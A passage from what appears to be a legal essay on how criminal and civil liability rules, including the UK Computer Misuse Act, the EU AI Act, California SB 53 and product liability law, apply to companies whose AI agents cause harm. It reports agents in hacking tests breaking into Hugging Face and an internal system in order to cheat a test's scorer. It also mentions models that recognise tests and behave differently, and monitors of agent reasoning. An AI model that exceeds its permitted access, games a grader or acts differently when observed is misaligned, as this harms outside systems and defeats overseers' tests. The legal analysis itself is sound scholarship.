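### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British prosecutors would face a similar problem. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies only to someone who intends to secure unauthorized access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI does not appear to have had that intent. The law firm says the law may not cover people who negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious harm online.

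Section 3 of the Act applies to a person who does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether the act will impair the computer's operation. Causing an act counts as doing it, so the section may suit agents better than the American offenses do. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorized, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know that their agents were doing anything to Hugging Face.

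The difference between knowledge and intent could matter in another case. Suppose a manager in London suspects that her company's agent is inside a competitor's network and refuses to read the logs because she doesn't want confirmation. An English jury could treat her refusal as evidence that she knew, and then consider whether she was reckless about the damage. An American prosecutor using (B) would still have to prove that she intended the access.

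### Was OpenAI reckless?

If a prosecutor could prove intentional access, they would also have to prove under (B) that OpenAI consciously took an unjustified risk of damage. Any new offense of recklessly releasing an agent would require the same proof.

Above the Law argues that the test "doesn't bear the hallmarks of criminal recklessness". It compares OpenAI to a carmaker that removes a car's brakes to run a crash test. AI companies routinely remove safeguards when they measure hacking ability, because they need to know what a model can do before they release it. OpenAI also tried to contain the agents and never told them to attack Hugging Face.

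The test-track comparison is a good answer to the claim that reducing safeguards was reckless in itself, but it is less convincing given the earlier warnings. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal system. A company whose car without brakes had smashed through the track's inner fence would need a very good reason to run another one two days later.

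OpenAI can point out that, before the tests resumed, it rebuilt the system and fixed the problems it had found. If the people who approved the restart sincerely believed that these changes would contain the agents, they may have been negligent rather than reckless. Their belief would be harder to accept if they also knew about the internet access in May.

OpenAI could also have used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of the agents in these evaluations, as it already did for most of its internal coding agents. Monitoring would not have stopped the agents from attempting their tasks, so the need to measure their full ability does not explain why OpenAI didn't do it. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitors available in early July may have been less effective, because OpenAI has since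 improved them with the benefit of hindsight.

The restart on July 7 is therefore better evidence of recklessness than the decision to turn off the safeguards. The published record does not show who made that decision or what they had heard. Without that information, a jury could not tell whether a particular person consciously took the risk or didn't understand it.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

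Anthropic discovered its own models' three intrusions only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review records of its hacking tests. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three affected organizations had not noticed. Techdirt explains that some of the models' instructions said they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

The case for recklessness looks weaker here. A company that wrongly believes its test is offline is not consciously risking an attack on outsiders, though it may be negligent if it doesn't check the connection. The published accounts do not describe earlier alerts like those at OpenAI. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if someone at Anthropic had suspected the error, or had seen signs of a real intrusion in the records and delayed the review.

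At least one of OpenAI's agents had reasoned that its attack might be unauthorized, while a Claude model that accepted its instructions would have treated the systems it entered as part of an exercise. If courts attributed a model's state of mind to its deployer, a company could therefore protect itself by falsely telling its agents that everything they see is simulated.

Companies that run such tests will now find it harder to say that an escape never occurred to them. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, and Mishcon de Reya expects the publicity to weaken any future claim that such an intrusion was unforeseeable. But the publicity is about hacking tests, so it gives a shop with a refund agent much less reason to expect that the agent will attack another company.

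### The executive order and the inquiries

On June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

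Cohen and colleagues think the order may have created new criminal and civil legal risks for companies that run agents with reduced safeguards. The order may make an investigation more likely, but only Congress can remove the requirement that access be intentional. The order also fits this case poorly, because the agents sought the data to cheat on a test.

Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. The public steps since then have been inquiries by state officials and a senator:

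- On August 4, Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach.
- Later that month, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI. He is examining whether its safety controls and oversight violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
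- On September 10, Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He called decisions by OpenAI's leadership "reckless", as Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, noted, but he was not applying a legal test.
- On November 2, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The department had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

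None of these steps is a criminal charge. Alabama's choice of consumer protection law makes sense because investigators can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what it did, and they don't have to show that anyone intended the intrusion. Subpoenas could also produce internal messages showing who knew about the warnings before July 7.

Hugging Face could sue, but a civil claim under section 1030 requires a violation of the statute, so the company would still have to prove intentional access. A negligence claim would not require that proof. According to Voss, a California law that took effect in January 2026 also prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and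 the two companies investigated the breach together.

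## How do duties to test and report change what a deployer is taken to know?

A duty to test lets a regulator punish a company for not testing, without having to prove what anyone there suspected. Test results and official warnings can later help prove what the company actually knew. Some laws also hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about. As of early December 2026, most of these rules bind developers, and the EU's main duties for deployers will not apply for another year.

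None of them would supply the intentional access that is missing in the Hugging Face case. They matter for offenses that require knowledge, recklessness or negligence, and for civil claims.

### Breaking the law by not testing

The EU's AI Act requires "providers" to test high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also test the system before marketing it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance.

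Suppose a software company in Milan sells an agent that screens job applications, and never tests whether it rejects older people. Once the duty to test applies, a regulator only has to show that the agent is high-risk and that the company did not test it properly. It does not have to show that anyone suspected a bias, or even that the agent had one. The agent's opacity is no excuse either, because the company can count rejections without explaining them.

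The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the Milan company launches its agent in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it may never owe the duty.

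artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also document this testing and report serious incidents. The rule took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that break the rules "intentionally or negligently". A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for careless testing, even if nobody there foresaw any danger.

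A deployer can also become a provider without realizing it. Under the Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A staffing agency that rents a general-purpose office agent and uses it to screen out weak applicants would therefore have to test it. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to tell such a company about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it technical access for testing. But the developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will probably include that prohibition in their terms, and the agency would then have to test the agent without the developer's help.

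If the law requires the manager in Milan to look for a particular kind of harm, it is harder for her to say that the possibility never occurred to her. Spanish courts reason similarly about bankers who ignore their duty to check where money comes from. But skipping a required test does not prove recklessness, because the manager may sincerely believe that her agent treats older people fairly.

### What deployers must do themselves

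Deployers have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* does not require them to test a high-risk system before they use it. They must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

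That phrase describes something weaker than knowledge. Suppose a recruiter in Lyon notices in 2028 that an agent has rejected all 40 applicants with a long gap in their work history, most of them mothers. She does not know why, and there may be an innocent explanation, but her agency would probably still have to suspend the agent and report the problem.

If nobody at the agency had opened the logs, it could say that it had no reason to consider that anything was wrong. This would be a poor defense, because the agency would be admitting another breach, this time of its duty to monitor. The logs would also still exist, so a court could see how easily somebody could have found the pattern.

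These duties will not apply to most of the deployers discussed so far. A shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has none of them, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop must still support its staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments weakened that duty and do not require the shop to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Duties to report

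California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with extremely large amounts of computing power. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

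Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face intrusion had to be reported. It injured nobody, but the agents were trying to trick the scorer of a test meant to measure hacking.

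The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report it. The European duty to act on a "reason to consider" leaves less room for delay. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to making it a crime to hide a bad test result. It applies to companies that put self-driving vehicles forward for authorization and to licensed operators of vehicles with no responsible driver on board. They commit an offense if they give the government false or misleading safety information, or withhold information they must provide. A more serious offense can apply if someone then dies or is seriously injured. They have a defense if they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

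Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist in three of 400 tests in heavy rain, and the company reports only its dry-weather tests. A prosecutor could compare the company's records with what it told the government, and nobody would have to explain why the car failed to detect the cyclists. However, the government does not expect the full authorization scheme to operate until the second half of 2027.

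| Law | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Developers | Applies, with enforcement since August |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes | Developers and deployers, under different tests | Applies since December 2 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers; deployers in a few cases | Applies to products marketed from December 9 |
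| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force |
| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Companies behind authorized vehicles, and licensed operators | Authorization scheme not yet operating |

### How warnings add up

Lawyers call information that reaches a person "notice", because a court can later infer from it that the person was aware of a danger. A warning letter on a manager's desk makes her claim that she had no idea much harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that she believed the warning.

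On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots that help users plan shootings. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. They called the problem a "growing threat" and gave examples of gun violence linked to AI. Their requests included blocking advice on buying a gun without a background check and having people review high-risk conversations about firearms.

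The letters create no legal duty, but if a similar shooting happens in 2027, the recipients will struggle to argue that nobody had thought of this danger. OpenAI's position is worse than most because the prosecutors specifically criticized its policies. They objected that the policies prohibit using ChatGPT for weapons without specifically mentioning firearms, and do not require OpenAI to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others. OpenAI could reply that it considered requiring such alerts and decided that the requirement would stop suicidal people from asking for help. That reply would defend the risk as justified but would not show that OpenAI was unaware of it.

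The letters went to the companies behind the chatbots, not to the thousands of businesses that rent their models. Suppose a sporting-goods store in Denver uses one of these models to answer customers' questions, and its manager learns the following over several months:

1. The model's system card warns that it sometimes ignores its restrictions during role play.
2. The developer emails its customers about a conversation in which the model explained how to avoid a background check.
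3. A newspaper reports on the prosecutors' letters.
4. An employee finds a log in which the store's own agent gave a customer the same advice.

The system card describes a general tendency and does not mention guns. The email identifies a specific danger, but at another business. The newspaper adds little except that prosecutors take the danger seriously. The log is by far the strongest evidence, because it shows that this agent has the fault in this store. If the manager leaves the agent running unchanged, a jury could easily find her reckless. If she tells the employee to stop reading logs, she may also be willfully blind to other cases.

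It matters whether the deployer saw each warning, because an unread warning email is usually evidence only of negligence. Developers may also be tempted to warn customers about everything to protect themselves. If a warning about background checks appears on page 190 of a document that lists 300 other problems, it is poor evidence that a store manager knew of the problem.

California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, so a report may give notice to the state without alerting the businesses that use the model.

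Public accusations can also count as notice. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University and now wants a law that would impose heavy fines and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. An accusation may be wrong, but a company that doesn't investigate a serious one will find it harder to say later that it sincerely thought there was no problem.

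### What a company should have known

Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to people who should have had it, whether or not they did. Under such a rule, the unread email could be enough to establish knowledge.

The EU's newest AI ban applies a similar standard to developers ("providers") but not to deployers. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome of the system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider didn't intend or know about the material. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material.

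Suppose a clothing store rents an agent that shows customers how a jacket would look on them, and a customer easily gets it to undress her colleague in a photo. The developer may have broken the ban even if it never tested for this, but the store has not, even if it knew the safeguards were poor. This division is sensible on the first day, because the developer built the safeguards. It is harder to defend after the store has received 50 complaints and changed nothing, though other laws may apply by then.

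Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, liability does not depend on what the manufacturer knew. Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains, but a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The new rules apply to products marketed after December 8, 2026, a date that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes to a recent correction of the text. Older products remain under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Agents change often, so many older ones will probably come under the new rules quickly.

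The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also changes what a victim has to prove. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that the victim suffered.
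- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that it is likely.

The last presumption could help the victims of an opaque agent most. Suppose a home-care robot drops a patient and nobody can find out why. If the patient can show that the robot probably had a fault, he doesn't have to identify it among the billions of numbers in its network.

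The duty to disclose covers only evidence that a company has, so a company that avoided bad results by never running tests could truthfully answer "we have none" without triggering the first presumption. But once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, failing to run a required safety test could trigger the second. Each law therefore closes a gap in the other, although not until 2027 at the earliest.

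The manufacturer has one defense that does depend on knowledge. It escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defense. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer itself knew. A robot maker that never looked for a fault loses the defense if a laboratory elsewhere had already published a way to find it.

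The directive will help few of the victims in earlier examples. It covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a customer's lost refund. It also targets manufacturers. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that outside developers can count as manufacturers if they make substantial unauthorized changes to software, but a shop that only rents an agent and gives it a few instructions probably would not count as one.

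California's AB 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy, does apply to the shop because it covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. It removes a defense but doesn't attribute any knowledge to the shop. A customer who sues for negligence still has to show that the shop was careless, and the shop can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The agent's opacity may help the shop make that argument, because the shop can claim that no reasonable test would have revealed the behavior.

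### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges and their cargo. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these tugs liable. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

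A tool that could reliably reveal what an agent was planning would have a similar effect. Suppose it cut the cost of finding a fault that would cause $20 million in harm from $200,000 to $2,000. Under the same judge's formula, the company would have to look for the fault if the chance of finding it exceeded 0.01 percent, rather than 1 percent. It could no longer defend itself by saying that its competitors didn't use the tool either.

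As the tools improve, some legal duties would become stricter even if their wording stayed the same. The largest developers must already use evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so relying on an evaluation that was good enough in 2026 may be a breach by 2029. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes a similar expectation for providers' measures against foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer's defense under the Product Liability Directive would also cover fewer cases, because more defects would be discoverable.

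Ignoring a better tool would not by itself mean that a company knew about a fault. The tug owners were careless, but nobody showed that they suspected a storm. A quick tool matters more for willful blindness once somebody suspects a fault, because a manager who could check in five minutes has few innocent reasons not to.

The change would affect developers first. A business that rents an agent usually cannot see the agent's internal activity, so a court could hardly blame it for not running a monitoring tool it could not use. The court might still blame it for choosing a supplier that offered no such monitoring, or for ignoring alerts the supplier passed on.

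### When the alarm is usually wrong

Today's tools are much less reliable than a radio, which makes their warnings hard to interpret. Suppose an airline checks 10,000 conversations with its booking agent, and the agent deliberately misleads the customer in 20 of them. The airline's tool catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest conversations.

The tool would flag about 18 deceptive conversations and 499 honest ones. Only about 3.5 percent of the 517 flags would be correct, so a flag gives the airline little reason to believe that a particular customer was misled. The total isn't informative either, because a completely honest agent would produce about 500 flags and the difference could easily be chance.

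A better tool, with a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, would flag the same 18 deceptive conversations and about one honest one, so about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. An honest agent would have produced only about one flag, so a manager who saw 19 would have a very strong reason to think that the agent was deceiving customers.

After a scandal, the 517 flags might look much worse than they were. A prosecutor could show jurors a report in which the word "deception" appears hundreds of times, and the jurors might not realize that a report on an honest agent would look similar. Companies that expect this may prefer not to install the tool, for the same reasons they avoid other tests.

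The airline can protect itself by following up. At two minutes each, one person could read all 517 conversations in about 17 hours and compare what the agent said with the airline's fares. A manager who has a sample checked and finds nothing has taken the warning seriously. A manager who ignores every flag because most are false is in a weaker position, though a court would have to consider how well she understood the error rate.

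### When a clean test should count

Existing laws give limited protection to a deployer that tests its agent and finds nothing wrong. A developer of the largest models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it has met its duties under Article 55, and compliance with a European harmonized standard creates a presumption in its favor. But these protections apply only to the duties that the code or standard covers, and they don't settle whether the developer was negligent or reckless under national law.

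Product liability law is similarly one-sided. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective, but following the rules does not prove that it wasn't.

The argument for stronger protection is that companies would know what testing to do and have a reason to do it. A small travel agency cannot hire experts to decide how much testing is enough, and it may give up on testing if a clean result would not help it in court. The argument against stronger protection is that an official checklist would soon become outdated. Developers could train their models to pass it, and some models recognize tests and behave differently in them. A company could also ignore a danger it knew about and still be safe from prosecution if that danger was not on the checklist.

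A clean test should count as evidence only about the harm it tested for. A clean test of the agency's refund promises is not evidence that the agent keeps passport numbers private. The test should also lose much of its value when the developer replaces the model or a customer sends in a screenshot of a false promise. A manager who has seen last spring's result contradicted cannot sincerely rely on it.

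Testing also forces a company to write down how much risk it accepts. If a provider sets a threshold of one serious error in 10,000 cases, and its system handles a million cases, it has accepted in writing about 100 serious errors. In Germany, a prosecutor might present that document as proof that the company foresaw the harm and resigned itself to it.

It would usually be unfair for a court to treat compliance as an admission of fault, because the AI Act requires providers to set thresholds and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The court should ask whether the threshold was reasonable. One error in 10,000 may be acceptable for a system that sorts job applications for a human to read, and far too many for one that sets radiation doses.

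### Testing for show

If clean results are valuable, some deployers will look for the easiest way to get one. Suppose an agent makes a false promise in 2 percent of conversations, and its deployer requires it to complete 100 test conversations without making one. The agent has about a 13 percent chance of passing (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If the deployer repeats the test until the agent passes, it has about a 76 percent chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. It can then show a court the passing run and leave out the failures.

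Procedural rules can make this harder. A company that sets its threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires, cannot lower it after seeing the results. A record of every run would show the nine failures, and a prosecutor who found them would have better evidence of awareness than if the company had never tested.

A company can also avoid learning about problems in ways that leave less evidence. It can ask only easy questions, or hire a consultant who knows he won't be hired again if his report is unwelcome. The developer of a refund agent might test it with 10,000 polite customers and no angry ones. Each of these decisions may have an innocent explanation, since no test can include everything.

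A court could consider what the company would have done with a bad result. Suppose a bank schedules its final safety test for a Thursday, after telling 2 million customers that the agent will be available on Friday morning. If nobody had the authority to postpone the launch, a clean result is poor evidence that the bank took the risk seriously, because a bad result could not have delayed the launch. The same test would be much stronger evidence if the bank had delayed two earlier launches because of bad test results.
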